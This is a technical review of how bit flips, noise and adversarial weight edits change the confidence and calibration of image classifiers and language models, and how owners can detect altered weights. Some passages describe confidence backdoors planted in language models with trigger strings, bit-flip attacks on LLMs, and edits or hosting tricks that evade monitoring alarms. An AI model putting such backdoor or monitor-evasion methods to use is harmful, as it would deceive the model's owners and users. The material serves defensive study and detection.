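Most of the networks in the table use group normalisation, which standardises activations within groups of channels for the current input. Replacing it with batch normalisation at a clipping limit of 0.1 roughly tripled the fall in confidence, from 3.7 to 12.2 points, and doubled the error rate under bit errors. Batch normalisation's fixed means and standard deviations may explain part of this difference. Many standard image classifiers use batch normalisation, so the difference matters when comparing these results with other research.

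Among the networks that started above 90% confidence, clipping each layer separately gave the smallest drop, 0.85 points. Stutz and colleagues had noticed that the first and last layers usually have much larger weights than the others, so a single limit for the whole network may constrain only a few layers.

The way a number format converts weights to integers can matter more than all of this. Many programs discard the fraction instead of rounding to the nearest whole number. In a 4-bit network with clipping at 0.1, discarding the fraction raised the clean error only from 5.29% to 5.81%. When 0.05% of the bits were wrong, the error was 5.75% with rounding and 90.40% with the fraction discarded. Two studies with the same architecture, bit width and bit error rate may therefore have tested very different disturbances.

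Stutz and colleagues also trained networks with random bit errors in the weights. With clipping at 0.1, this reduced the classification error at a 1% bit error rate from 8.93% to 7.41%. Without clipping, such training preserved the distributions of logits and confidences less well than clipping alone did. Training on one fixed pattern of bit errors was much less useful, apparently because the network adapted to those particular errors rather than learning to tolerate errors in general. A network trained with 2.5% of its bits wrong in a fixed pattern had a classification error of 7.87% on that pattern, but 14.14% when only a subset of those bits, 1% of the total, was wrong.

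Few results in other recent work on fault-tolerant training can be compared with these confidences. Yayla and Kumar, and Pranto and colleagues, judge their methods by accuracy. Mahmoud and colleagues measured log-loss in *HarDNN*, but not after weight errors.

### Gaussian noise and the entropy of repeated predictions

Entropy after weight changes is the subject of a bachelor's thesis from Chalmers University of Technology. Al Shaar, Ekström and colleagues (2024), in *ClaudesLens*, added random Gaussian noise to every weight of three classifiers of handwritten digits. They drew the noise ten times at each of four standard deviations. Averaged over the draws, the accuracy losses in percentage points were:

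| Standard deviation of the noise | Single-layer model, 7,840 weights | ConvNeXt | Vision transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.1 | 83.8 | 85.8 |
| 0.5 | 31.0 | 83.9 | 84.8 |
| 1 | 58.8 | 83.5 | 84.8 |
| 10 | 78.3 | 83.9 | 85.0 |

The two deep networks, ConvNeXt and the vision transformer, had already collapsed at the lowest noise level, so only the single-layer model shows a gradual effect. Noise that has a mild effect on one network can therefore make another collapse.

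In this thesis, Al Shaar and colleagues counted the labels that the ten noisy copies predicted for each image and computed the entropy of those counts, not of the softmax outputs. If eight copies predict "7" and two predict "1", the entropy is 0.50 nats. If all ten predict "7", it is zero, even if each copy gives "7" a probability of only 0.4. Ten copies that each give a different digit a probability of 0.99 produce the maximum entropy of 2.30 nats, although the entropy of each output is close to zero. The entropy of the counts therefore measures how much the label depends on the noise, not how certain an edited model appears to its user.

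They expected high-entropy images to be misclassified more often. Their published stability scores combine accuracy with the correlation between entropy and correctness under several weightings, so the correlation itself can be calculated. In the single-layer model it was about −0.65 at a noise level of 0.1, −0.87 at 0.5, −0.72 at 1 and −0.08 at 10. For both deep networks it stayed within 0.03 of zero at every level. The entropy of repeated predictions therefore helped identify errors only where the noise left part of the classifier working. Some of the correlation follows from how the entropy is defined, because an image that all ten copies classify correctly must have zero entropy.

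Al Shaar and colleagues also plotted the average probability of the correct class. They suggest that the noise made the deep networks' logits so large that softmax gave one class a probability of 1 and every other class 0. If so, these networks remained almost certain of their predictions even though only about one in ten was correct. Stutz and colleagues, by contrast, found that random errors always lowered mean confidence in their experiments. The two results are compatible because a bit flip in a quantized network leaves the weight within the original range, whereas Gaussian noise is unbounded and changes every weight.

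### Single bit flips in language models

Wang, Larson and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Single-Bit Flips on LLMs and Their Backbone-Matched VLMs*, studied chosen bit flips in language models rather than image classifiers. They used five search methods to select 64 bits each in three language models, and flipped one bit at a time, restoring it before flipping the next. They then measured accuracy on 1,140 four-option exam questions and perplexity on a set of Wikipedia texts. Perplexity is e raised to the average log-loss per token, where a token is a word or part of a word. The clean Llama-2-7B model had a perplexity of 8.43, or 2.13 nats per token. A perplexity of 1,000 corresponds to 6.91 nats.

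For Llama-2-7B, 61 of the 64 bits that the search method AttentionBreaker selected raised perplexity to 1,000 or more. For 63 of the 64 bits, the relative drop in accuracy was between 10% and 50%. Many of these edited models may have been doing no better than guessing, because the clean model answered 47.1% of the questions correctly and guessing among four options gives 25%, a relative drop of 47%.

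The scoring method probably also inflated the reported accuracy. For 60 of the 64 bits, at least 90% of the answers began with something other than A, B, C or D. If those answers had counted as wrong, accuracy could not have exceeded 10%, a relative drop of at least 79%. The published drops make sense only if the scoring method compares the four letters with each other and ignores the rest of the vocabulary.

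Most of the selected bits also did not sharply raise perplexity. The other four search methods selected 256 bits in Llama-2-7B, and only eight of them raised perplexity to 1,000 or more. Of the 64 bits selected in Mistral-7B by the progressive bit search of Rakin and colleagues, 44 lowered accuracy by at least half, but only six raised perplexity to 1,000 or more. In Gemma-2-2B, none of the AttentionBreaker bits raised perplexity to 100 or lowered accuracy by 10%. Neither measure was consistently more sensitive, and the two were computed on different texts.

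Wang and colleagues also recorded how often an edited model gave the same answer to different questions. With progressive bit search on Llama-2-7B, at least 14 of the 64 bits caused the model to give a single answer to more than half of the questions, while accuracy dropped by less than 10%. That answer was usually "A". An evaluator of an image classifier can look for the same effect by counting how often the edited model predicts each class. The perplexity results are harder to transfer, because a language model can move probability to tens of thousands of tokens that aren't valid answers, while an image classifier has to divide all of it among its classes.

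### Adversarial weight edits

A limited search of preprints found no measurements of ECE, Brier score or entropy after adversarial weight edits, though they may exist elsewhere. The search also found none for ensembles, which average the predictions of several networks, or for Bayesian networks, which average over many plausible sets of weights. *Few-Shot Testing* (2024) applies a Bayesian method to networks in memristors, a type of electronic memory, but it studies random bit flips, not adversarial ones. It reports how often the method's uncertainty estimates cover the effect of the faults rather than ECE.

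*Stealthy Attack on Algorithmic-Protected DNNs via Smart Bit Flipping* (2021) tests deliberately chosen bit flips. After 30 to 101 flips, classifiers trained to resist adversarial examples lost no more than 1% of their accuracy on normal inputs, but their robustness to adversarial examples fell by 59.9% to 72.9%. The paper shows confidences for a few example images, which can't replace averages over a test set.

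The 2021 study by Stutz and colleagues comes closest to a direct comparison between random and chosen flips. Their search had full access to the network and could flip up to 320 bits, at most one per weight. They used 100 images to find the flips and 9,000 others to measure the error, and they reported the worst result from 80 restarts. The chosen flips raised the error of the network with clipping at 0.05 to 60.76%, while about 440,000 random flips had raised it to only 7.18%.

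With the random flips, this network's mean confidence was 94.73% (table above). For the chosen flips, the study reports only the error. Accuracy was 39%, but mean confidence could lie anywhere from 10% to 100%, so the network could be underconfident by up to 29 points or overconfident by up to 61.

An untargeted attack aims to maximise log-loss, which suggests that it will produce overconfidence. A network that spreads its probability evenly over ten classes has a log-loss of 2.30 nats, and the loss can exceed that only if the correct classes get less than an even share. Confident errors are the most effective way to achieve this. Stutz and colleagues mention that during training, the loss with adversarial flips could easily be ten or a hundred times the clean loss. A clean loss of 0.25 nats would then rise to between 2.5 and 25. They also found that the bit-flip attack of Rakin and colleagues,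 applied to their networks, tended to end with the same class predicted for every image while the loss kept rising. Accuracy can hardly fall further by then, so a rising loss means the correct classes keep losing probability.

Other searches target a fixed label by flipping the bits that most increase its probability on every image, whatever the image shows. On the unclipped network, such a search reached an error of 91.18% with 320 flips, while an untargeted search across all layers reached only 8.54%. When this method succeeds, it probably produces high confidence in one class. An attacker could instead target calibration itself, rather than high log-loss or a fixed label, and push confidence up or down.

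Adversarial edits can also target the few weights that matter most. Galil and colleagues found that protecting just 0.001% of the weights, roughly 120 in ResNet-18, halved the effect of the bit-flip attack on ResNet-18 and ResNet-50. Protecting 1% cancelled its effect on every model they tried. *SANAI* (2026), which proposes an error-correcting code for stored weights, likewise traces the damage in a ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10 to the top 1% of weights. A test that flips a few random bits will usually miss these weights.

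Missing the most sensitive weights is only part of the explanation. At a bit error rate of 1%, about 4,400 random flips would land in the most sensitive 1% of SimpleNet's weights, many times the attacker's 320. Those random flips push the logits in different directions and partly cancel, while the attacker's flips reinforce each other. An evaluator can't easily predict which flips will do this. Abumandour and colleagues measured how many intermediate activations each flip disturbed. In quantized weights, the most damaging flips were not reliably those that disturbed the most activations.

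Some protection against random bit errors also works against adversarially chosen flips, at least for accuracy. With 320 chosen flips on CIFAR-10, the worst error was 91.18% without clipping and 60.76% with clipping at 0.05. Adding training with random errors in 2% of the bits reduced it to 33.86%, not far above the 26.22% that Stutz and colleagues achieved by training on adversarial flips. On MNIST, however, clipping alone left an error of 85.09% after only 80 flips, and even the best CIFAR-10 network had an error of 77.43% after 640. It is an open question whether the networks whose confidence stayed steady under random errors would also have steady confidence under chosen flips. Testing this would take little extra computation, since the run that produces each label also produces its probabilities.

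## What a fall in mean confidence means for reliability

Whether a fall in mean predictive confidence means an edited model has become less reliable depends on how its accuracy changed and which predictions lost confidence. The same fall can occur in a classifier whose accuracy has collapsed and in one that gives exactly the same answers as before the edit. Some edits also make accuracy collapse while raising mean confidence.

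### Three edits to one model

The table compares a hypothetical ten-class model, which has 92% accuracy and 96% mean confidence, with three edited versions. The lowest possible ECE is the absolute confidence gap. ECE is highest when every wrong prediction has a confidence of 1 and the correct predictions account for the rest of the mean, provided the bins are narrow enough to separate the two groups.

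| Model | Accuracy | Mean confidence | Confidence gap | Lowest ECE | Highest ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 92% | 96% | +4 points | 4% | 12% |
| Edit A | 92% | 80% | −12 points | 12% | 28% |
| Edit B | 60% | 62% | +2 points | 2% | 78% |
| Edit C | 10% | 99% | +89 points | 89% | 91% |

Edit A changes none of the answers, but it leaves the model underconfident, so anyone who takes its 80% confidence as its chance of being right will trust it too little. Edit B makes the model wrong four times in ten, but its confidence gap is smaller than the clean model's because confidence fell 34 points and accuracy fell 32. Edit C reduces the model to guessing and makes it more confident than before.

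Ranking these models by mean confidence alone would put edit C first and edit B last, but ranking them by confidence gap would put edit B first, ahead of the clean model. Edit B also has by far the widest range of possible ECE, so its small gap is weak evidence of how well its confidence matches its accuracy on individual predictions.

Confidence can also fall faster or slower than accuracy in real networks. Stutz and colleagues found that random bit errors lowered confidence more than accuracy in a network trained with label smoothing, but less than accuracy in one trained without clipping or smoothing.

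### The same mean confidence at an acceptance threshold

Two edits can match in both accuracy and mean confidence and still have very different consequences. Suppose the system automatically accepts predictions with a confidence of at least 0.9 and sends the rest to a reviewer. Edit A comes in two versions, A1 and A2, which keep every label. On 1,000 test inputs, the clean model and both versions make the same 80 errors, but the threshold lets different numbers of them through:

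| Model | Accepted | Errors among accepted | Selective risk | Sent to a reviewer | Errors among those |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 850 | 17 | 2.0% | 150 | 63 |
| Edit A1 | 400 | 2 | 0.5% | 600 | 78 |
| Edit A2 | 400 | 40 | 10.0% | 600 | 40 |

Edit A1 creates 450 extra reviews and prevents 15 errors from passing, which is 30 extra reviews for each error prevented. Edit A2 also creates 450 extra reviews, but it lets through 23 more errors than the clean model. Accepting 400 inputs at random would let through only 32 errors on average, so under A2 the threshold is worse than random selection.

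The usual averages barely differ between A1 and A2, although the number of accepted errors differs by a factor of 20. If both have an average confidence of 0.95 on accepted inputs and 0.70 on the others, each has a mean confidence of 0.80 and a confidence gap of −12 points. With one bin for each group, ECE is 12% for A1 and 16% for A2.

### Why the ranking matters more than the mean

The owner of the system can repair A1 by lowering the threshold until the model accepts 850 inputs again. If the edit preserved the ranking by confidence, these are the same 850 inputs as before, with the same 17 errors. No threshold repairs A2, because its 400 most confident predictions include 40 errors, so any threshold that accepts at least 400 inputs also accepts at least 40 errors.

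For this reason, Galil and El-Yaniv (2021), in *Disrupting Deep Uncertainty Estimation Without Harming Accuracy*, judge a confidence score only by how it orders the predictions. The scores don't have to be probabilities. But their values matter when a decision uses them directly. Emde and colleagues give the example of a lender that prices loans by the predicted risk of default. Its loans become uncompetitive if it overestimates the risk, and it takes unexpected losses if it underestimates it.

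Rescaling the logits leaves every predicted label unchanged, but with more than two classes it only approximately preserves the ranking of predictions by confidence. This ranking approaches a ranking by logit margin as the scaling factor grows, and a ranking by the top logit's lead over the average logit as the factor shrinks towards zero. Ranking predictions by logit margin avoids this effect because rescaling preserves that order exactly.

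Multiplying the logits by a large factor also creates ties in confidence. With ten classes, 32-bit arithmetic rounds the confidence to exactly 1 once the logit margin exceeds 20. An edit that multiplies all logits by ten therefore gives a confidence of 1 to every input that had a margin above 2. The threshold then accepts all of these inputs, and confidence no longer ranks them.

### Attacks on inputs that target confidence

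Galil and El-Yaniv designed an attack that damages the ranking of predictions by confidence without changing any predicted label. The attack slightly alters an image's pixels to lower the classifier's confidence when its prediction is right and raise it when the prediction is wrong. If an alteration would change the label, the attack halves the size of the alteration and tries again.

In one test, the attacker had no access to the target's weights and used ten similar networks to choose the alterations. ResNet50's accuracy on ImageNet stayed at 76.01%, but its AURC rose from 0.070 to 0.457. Ranking the images at random would give an AURC of about 0.24, the overall error rate. When the attacker had access to the weights, AURC rose to 0.555. The highest possible value at this accuracy is about 0.58, reached when every error has higher confidence than every correct prediction.

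More elaborate confidence estimates failed too. Galil and El-Yaniv attacked SelectiveNet, a network with a separate output trained to decide which inputs to reject. In one version, the error rate on accepted inputs rose from 0.67% to 8.29%, higher than the network's error rate on all inputs (6.46%). An ensemble of five ResNet50 networks was less affected than a single one, but its AURC still rose from 0.064 to 0.381. *Evasion Attacks Against Bayesian Predictive Models* (2025) tested a Bayesian digit classifier on a mixture of digits and images from outside its training classes. Accepting only the lowest-entropy predictions worked well before the attack, but the attack sharply reduced accuracy on the accepted inputs at every threshold.

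Obadinma, Zhu and Guo (2024), in *Calibration Attacks*, compared four attacks that keep every label. Two of them lower or raise confidence on all inputs. The "maximum miscalibration" attack raises it on errors and lowers it on correct predictions, and the last attack moves each confidence towards a random target. For a ResNet-50 with an accuracy of 88.1% on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in a hundred classes, the results were:

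| Attack | Mean confidence | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| None | 91.6% | 5.2% |
| Underconfidence | 46.5% | 54.0% |
| Overconfidence | 99.6% | 12.4% |
| Maximum miscalibration | 50.2% | 60.6% |
| Random confidence | 51.4% | 55.8% |

Three of the attacks roughly halve mean confidence, and their ECE values differ by less than seven points. But the underconfidence attack lowers all confidences, while maximum miscalibration is meant to reverse the ranking of predictions by confidence, and the random attack is meant to scramble it. An evaluator would need selective risk or AURC to tell the three apart.

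An attack on confidence can also improve calibration. On Caltech-101, another photo dataset, the overconfidence attack lowered ResNet-50's ECE from 3.5% to 2.8%, because the network had been underconfident by about three points. Emde and colleagues found a larger improvement on ImageNet, where raising the confidence of every predicted label lowered ECE from 9.03% to 0.91% in a ResNet-50 trained to resist adversarial examples. The same attack increased ECE from 3.70% to 23.72% in a normally trained ResNet-50. A stable or improved ECE therefore doesn't prove that nobody has tampered with the confidence.

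High confidence is easier to lower than to raise. For CIFAR-100 images with a confidence near 90%, Obadinma and colleagues needed an average of 8.5 model queries to lower it to about 78% and 36.5 to raise it to 99%. Softmax explains part of this difference, because with two classes the increase requires a change in the logit margin about 2.6 times as large as the decrease does. The same arithmetic applies to weight edits.

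Ledda, Angioni and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Attacks Against Uncertainty Quantification*, classify attacks by the harm they do to the user. Overconfidence attacks harm the system's integrity because it accepts predictions it should have flagged. Underconfidence attacks harm its availability because reviewers get unnecessary work or users disregard its output. Their experiments cover only overconfidence attacks. A rise or fall in mean confidence is an unreliable guide to these harms, though. For example, edit A2 lowers mean confidence, but more errors pass the threshold.

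*On the Robustness of Adversarial Training Against Uncertainty Attacks* (Ledda, Scodeller and colleagues, 2024) measures the range of entropies that an attacker can reach by altering each input. A narrower range limits all the attacks above, because they work by moving the uncertainty up or down. Networks trained to resist adversarial examples had narrower ranges on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. The experiments did not test whether this training also limits the effect of weight edits on confidence.

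### Reversed confidence in vision-language models

In August 2026, Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues extended this research to models that answer questions about images in words (*Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer*). They changed only the image and required the full answer to stay the same, character for character. They tested seven ways of measuring confidence on four models and three sets of questions, 84 combinations in all.

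The main measure is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. It would be 0.5 if confidence were unrelated to correctness. The attack pushed it below 0.5 in 83 of the 84 combinations. Mean AURC, where lower is better, rose from 0.30 to 0.80.

Another test used an acceptance threshold that let through 10% of wrong answers before the attack. In the worst case, the attacked system accepted 84.8% of the wrong answers it had previously rejected. For one model, accuracy among accepted answers fell from 74.4% to 18.2% on a test set where accepting every answer would have given 50%.

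These results assume that the attacker knows which answers are correct. Khanmohammadi and colleagues also tested an attacker who doesn't know this and just lowers high confidences and raises low ones. For the two confidence measures tested this way, the ranking still fell below chance on every model and set of questions, though not as far. The attack works because the original confidence indicates which answers are probably correct.

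### What carries over to weight edits

These attacks all show that a classifier's confidence ranking can change while its labels stay the same. This is also true of weight edits, and accuracy checks miss the change in both cases. The effect sizes don't carry over, because an attacker who alters inputs can choose a separate change for each image, while a weight edit has to work on all images at once. Khanmohammadi and colleagues found no single image alteration that reversed confidence across many images, which suggests that a universal change is harder to find. But this is only weak evidence about weights, since a weight edit can affect far more of the network's calculation than an image alteration can.

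A weight edit has no access to the correct label of a new input, only to information that the network already computes. If the clean model gives a random correct prediction higher confidence than a random wrong one 80% of the time, exactly reversing its confidence ranking would reduce this to 20%. Lowering it further on new inputs would require a better internal indicator of errors than the original confidence.

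Other weight attacks have also pursued a harmful aim while limiting side effects. *Versatile Weight Attack via Flipping Limited Bits* (2022) describes an earlier method that makes a network misclassify chosen inputs while preserving accuracy on the others and changing the parameters as little as possible. *Stealthy Attack on Algorithmic-Protected DNNs via Smart Bit Flipping* describes an attack that removes resistance to adversarial examples while preserving accuracy. An attacker could aim instead to reverse a network's confidence ranking, but neither experiment shows how many bits that would take.

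### Certified calibration

Emde and colleagues also calculate the most damage an attack on the inputs could do. They start with a guarantee for each input that no alteration up to a given size changes the label or moves the confidence outside a known range. Such guarantees come from classifiers that average their predictions over many noisy copies of the input.

The top-label Brier score is worst when each correct prediction has the lowest confidence in its range and each wrong prediction has the highest. Suppose a model is right 90% of the time, always has a confidence of 0.90, and an attack can move each confidence by at most 0.05. The Brier score is 0.09 before the attack and at worst 0.9 × 0.15² + 0.1 × 0.95² ≈ 0.11 after it.

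The worst ECE is harder to find because a small change can move a prediction into another bin and alter which errors cancel. Emde and colleagues search for it numerically, so the true worst case could be higher than their result, which they call an approximate certificate.

These guarantees do not cover weight edits, but the Brier calculation would still work if someone could bound the confidences. Suppose someone proves that no edit within a given budget moves any logit by more than d. The top class's odds against all other classes combined then change by at most a factor of exp(2d). For d = 0.25, a confidence of 0.90 stays between 0.85 and 0.94, and the label stays the same if the top logit exceeds the next by more than 0.5. A budget that allows flips of high exponent bits would give a far larger d and no useful guarantee.

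### A confidence backdoor in the weights

In *Uncertainty is Fragile*, Zeng, Jin and colleagues (2024) changed the weights of four language models with 7 to 34 billion parameters, training them to become uncertain about multiple-choice questions that contained a trigger. The trigger could be a short inserted string, a slightly different phrase before the answer, or a Shakespearean style.

The training used 2,000 questions and LoRA, a method that trains small matrices that are added to the existing weights. For questions with the trigger, the training rewarded an even spread of probability over the six options. A second term rewarded the model for keeping its original answer. These two aims conflict slightly because a perfectly even spread has no top answer. The intended result is therefore a nearly flat distribution in which the original answer is still slightly more probable than the others.

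With the inserted string, the attack succeeded on 97.2% of test questions for one model and on 100% for the other three. An attack counted as successful if the trigger increased the entropy by any amount. Zeng and colleagues used a second measure, based on how many options the model needs to list to be reasonably sure of including the correct one, and reported the lower of the two success rates. Neither rate measures how large the increase was. To show that answers stayed the same, they compared accuracies, which can match even if individual answers change.

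The backdoor was hard to remove. In one model, further training on 2,000 clean questions left its success rate at 100%, and deleting the 20% of weights closest to zero reduced it to 76.8%. On medical exam questions, which were not part of the training, the backdoor's success rate was only 57.2% in that model but high in the other three. The experiment confirms that someone who can retrain a model can control its confidence separately from its accuracy. It does not establish that a few bit flips could do the same, and it covers only lowered confidence on multiple-choice questions.

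### Refitting one temperature

An evaluator with trusted labelled data can test whether an edit has merely changed the scale of the logits. The evaluator splits the data in two and uses one half to find the temperature, a single number that divides all the logits, that gives the edited model the lowest average log-loss. The other half shows how much the refitting helped. Doing the same for the clean model gives a reference. In this invented example, two edits increase log-loss equally:

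| Model | Log-loss before refitting | Best temperature | Log-loss after refitting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.30 | 1.2 | 0.28 |
| Edit that halves all logits | 0.40 | 0.6 | 0.28 |
| Edit that mixes up the ranking | 0.40 | 1.5 | 0.37 |

Refitting the temperature completely repairs the halved logits, and the best temperature also halves, which shows the factor by which the logits were scaled. The damage that refitting repairs was a global change of scale. For the other edit, refitting lowers the log-loss by only 0.03 nats, leaving it 0.09 nats above that of the refitted clean model. A first interpretation is that this remainder measures information about the correct class that the outputs no longer contain. If the per-input differences in log-loss between the two refitted models have a standard deviation of 0.5, then with 1,000 test inputs the remainder has a standard error of 0.016, so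 0.09 is well above the noise but a remainder of 0.02 could be noise.

The evaluator should use log-loss for this test because ECE can be low even when an edit has destroyed the model's ability to classify. Suppose edit C returns the same output for every image and the ten classes are equally common. The best temperature is infinitely high and gives every class a probability of 10%. ECE falls to zero, but log-loss is 2.30 nats, the same as for guessing.

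The remainder doesn't always mean lost information. An edit that adds 3 to the logit for "ship" on every image can change many labels, and no temperature can undo that, but subtracting 3 from the same logit restores every output. To check for this kind of shift, the evaluator can refit a separate offset for each class along with the temperature. A reversed ranking, where correct predictions tend to get lower confidence than wrong ones, can also retain information. A single temperature can't repair the ranking because it moves all confidences in the same direction, and the repair would have to raise some and lower others. But someone who knows about the reversal could still use low confidence as a sign that a prediction is probably correct. Earlier layers can also retain information that the logits have lost.

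Even a complete repair on the test data does not rule out a backdoor, because trusted data will rarely contain the attacker's trigger. Rare damage can also be too small to notice in the average. If an edit adds 5 nats to the log-loss of 20 inputs out of 10,000, the average rises by only 0.01 nats. The test also does not identify the cause, since a software update that rescales the logits produces the same result as an attacker who rescales them deliberately.

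## Using confidence and entropy as an alarm for altered weights

Refitting a temperature requires labelled data and some reason to suspect an edit. The owner of a classifier can run an easier check routinely and without labels, by testing whether the model still gives the outputs it gave when it was clean.

### Repeating a fixed test

The owner runs the clean model on a fixed set of inputs and stores the outputs where an attacker can't alter them. Later, the owner runs the deployed model on the same inputs and raises an alarm if any output differs from the stored one by more than a threshold. The threshold can be just above the largest difference between repeated runs of the clean model on the deployment hardware.

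Logits are the best record to store for each output. Confidence and entropy alone can miss an edit, because neither depends on which class gets which probability. If an edit changes an output from 0.7 for "cat" and 0.3 for "dog" to 0.3 for "cat" and 0.7 for "dog", the label changes, but confidence stays at 0.7 and entropy at 0.61 nats. Logits show this change, and they also show changes in near-certain outputs.

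A fixed test can be fast enough to run constantly. The hardware design in *Periodic Online Testing for Sparse Systolic Tensor Arrays* (2025) runs four test inputs whenever a chip loads a new block of weights, which adds four clock cycles per block. The test is designed to detect permanently stuck circuits rather than edited weights, and it misses some of these faults because the loaded weights don't exercise every part of the multipliers.

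### Choosing sensitive test inputs

Disturbances are much easier to detect on some inputs than on others. In *Optimizing Selective Protection for CNN Resilience*, Mahmoud, Hari and colleagues flipped single bits in the activations of seven ImageNet classifiers, with 1,000 flips per image. For 1,000 images classified by AlexNet, they compared the number of flips that changed the label with the image's probability margin. The Spearman rank correlation was −0.93 for margin and −0.87 for confidence, where −1 means that one ranking exactly reverses the other. On images with a margin below 0.01, an average of 11.9% of the flips changed the label, compared with less than 1% over all images.

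Mahmoud and colleagues use the margin to decide which predictions to compute a second time. Repeating an average of 17% of predictions caught 90% of the errors that changed a label, while a rule based on confidence had to repeat 31% to catch as many. Repetition catches momentary errors because they are gone by the second run, but a network with altered stored weights would give the same wrong label both times. A small margin therefore shows that a prediction is easy to overturn, not that anyone has changed the weights. It can still help an owner pick inputs for the fixed test.

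Researchers have also constructed sensitive inputs. *The Fingerprinting Paradox* (Hoque, Riya and colleagues, 2026) compares five methods of doing this for model owners who rent computing from another company and see only the predicted labels. One method alters images until several classes have nearly equal probability. Across 270 modified networks, including some with flipped bits, backdoors or pruned weights, the constructed inputs changed label more often than ordinary images did, by 5.9 to 42.3 percentage points depending on the method.

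Testing with images that are sensitive to weight changes can greatly reduce the number of test inputs needed. Suppose an edit changes the label of 2% of ordinary images and 40% of sensitive ones. If the changes are independent, the owner needs 149 ordinary images for a 95% chance of seeing at least one changed label, but only six sensitive ones.

### A test with a single input

*Few-Shot Testing* (2024) uses one artificial input to detect weight errors in networks stored in memristors. An optimiser adjusts this input until the clean network's logits are as close together as possible. Weight errors tend to push the logits apart, so the alarm goes off when the logits' standard deviation exceeds the clean value by a set offset.

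The method monitors the logits rather than confidence or entropy, which are computed from them. Entropy is highest when the logits are equal, and a small standard deviation s among the logits lowers it by about s²/2. A standard deviation of 0.3 therefore lowers entropy by only about 0.045 nats, so an alarm based on entropy would respond weakly to small errors.

The simulated faults were random bit flips, random changes in the state of memory cells, and two kinds of noise in the cells' electrical conductance. Each setting had 1,000 runs. The alarm detected between 96.8% and 100% of faults spread over the whole network. The lowest detection rate was 88.8% when faults affected only 10% of the layers. The alarm missed up to 5% of cases in which accuracy fell by 0.5% or less.

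The detection rates depend heavily on the threshold. For one network with noisy weights, the alarm caught 97.0% of cases at an offset of 0.43 but only 18.6% at 0.45. The study gives no false-alarm rate. This omission matters for memristors because their conductance can drift with temperature.

A test input with nearly equal logits is also poorly suited to detecting rescaling. Suppose the standard deviation of its logits is 0.02 in the clean model and the alarm threshold is 0.10. Doubling the last layer's weights and biases raises the standard deviation only to 0.04, so the alarm does not trigger, although the same edit can raise the confidence of many real predictions above an acceptance threshold. A fixed test should therefore also include inputs with clear margins.

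### Watching live traffic

An owner can instead monitor the confidence or entropy of predictions on live inputs, without interrupting the service. But the inputs change too. If the mean confidence of a traffic-camera classifier falls from 0.92 to 0.80, the cause may be fog rather than an edit. Easier inputs can also hide a fall in confidence caused by an edit. Running the fixed test after a live alarm helps tell these causes apart, because fog doesn't change the stored test images.

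In *Concurrent Self-testing of Neural Networks Using Uncertainty Fingerprint*, Ahmed and Tahoori (2024) add a second output layer to the classifier to detect altered weights. They train it so that its largest output, the "uncertainty fingerprint", is close to 1 for every input. The alarm goes off when the fingerprint falls outside the range it has for most inputs to the intact network. They assume that live inputs resemble the training data, so the method doesn't distinguish altered weights from a change in the inputs, such as fog.

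Ahmed and Tahoori tested random faults in networks whose weights are all +1 or −1. When the faults had ruined a network, the alarm usually flagged nearly every input, although the median share flagged was about 85% in one CIFAR-10 setting. On intact networks, it falsely flagged 7.25% to 12.5% of inputs, depending on the data set. They report that an earlier method, based on scores such as the largest logit, would catch every fault only with false-alarm rates of 45% to 69% on CIFAR-10 and 97% to 98% on a set of house-number photographs.

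Counting alarms over many inputs is more informative than reacting to each one. In the CIFAR-10 test, the intact network triggered an alarm on 9.7% of inputs, and a fault that reduced accuracy by about 2% raised this to around 20%, so a single alarm is only weak evidence of a fault. But over 1,000 independent inputs, the intact network would produce about 97 alarms with a standard deviation of nine, so 200 alarms would be strong evidence that something had changed.

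### Extremely high or low confidence

A flip in a high-order bit can saturate the outputs and produce a confidence score far above or below the normal range, depending on how the score is calculated. *ProGIP*, a master's thesis (Joshi, 2024), uses this to tell hardware faults from unfamiliar inputs. It starts with two existing detectors of unfamiliar inputs, which give each input a confidence score. One divides the logits by a large temperature before applying softmax, so its average score in a ten-class ResNet was about 0.101 for both familiar and unfamiliar images. A high-order flip could push that score close to 1. The other uses the negative distance from the training data. Its average scores for the two kinds of images were −172 and −126, and a flip produced a score of about −220 billion.

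Joshi set the alarm limits well outside the range of scores on the training data. These limits and a second check on gradients caught 98.76% of the failures that the simulated faults caused, with no false alarms on fault-free runs in which the system had given correct results. However, Joshi flipped bits in layer outputs and assumed that error correction protects the stored weights. An edit that lowers confidence from 0.95 to 0.80 could also stay well inside the limits.

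An alarm based on confidence or entropy needs a separate check for invalid values. In PyTorch, which Joshi used, testing whether an invalid value is greater than a number returns "false". An alarm set to go off when the score exceeds a limit would therefore not go off when the calculation has failed completely.

### How many alarms are real

Most of a detector's alarms can be false, even if it catches every alteration, when alterations are rare. Suppose a detector has a 1% false-alarm rate and one check in 1,000 involves an altered model. Out of 100,000 checks, 100 involve an altered model, and all of them trigger an alarm. Of the other 99,900 checks, 1% trigger an alarm, which adds 999 false alarms. Of the 1,099 alarms, 100 are real, or about 9%.

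At a false-alarm rate of 7.25%, the lowest in Ahmed and Tahoori's main results, only 1.4% of alarms would be real if each input counted as a separate check. At a rate of 0.01%, 91% would be real. Adding a second check can lower the rate that much if its false alarms have different causes. Two independent checks, each with a 1% false-alarm rate, would both raise a false alarm only 0.01% of the time. Testing the same foggy images twice would not help, because the fog would trigger both alarms.

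### Edits that avoid the alarm

The main objection to these alarms is that most tests use random faults, while an attacker can choose an edit that leaves the monitored outputs unchanged. As a rough count, a fixed test with 100 inputs and ten classes monitors 900 independent differences between logits. If the network has ten million weights, keeping those 900 numbers constant still leaves almost all directions open for small changes to the weights. Bit flips allow less precise adjustments, so avoiding the alarm with a few flips is harder. An edit with a hidden trigger may change nothing on ordinary test inputs.

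Keeping the test inputs secret and replacing them regularly makes such an edit harder to find. This offers less protection against a dishonest hosting company. Hoque and colleagues show that such a company can often recognise the test inputs and answer them with an intact copy of the model. The alarm must also be out of the attacker's reach. *BARE-AI* proposes building monitors into the hardware, and says these do not share the attack surface of the stored weights.

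### Checking the weights directly

An owner with access to the weights can check them for changes without running the model, by using a cryptographic hash. A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string, and even a one-bit change almost certainly produces a different string. With a modern hash function, nobody knows a practical way to make an altered file that matches the original's hash. If the owner stores the clean file's hash safely, they can compare it with a new one to detect any change to the file, including edits that leave every test output the same.

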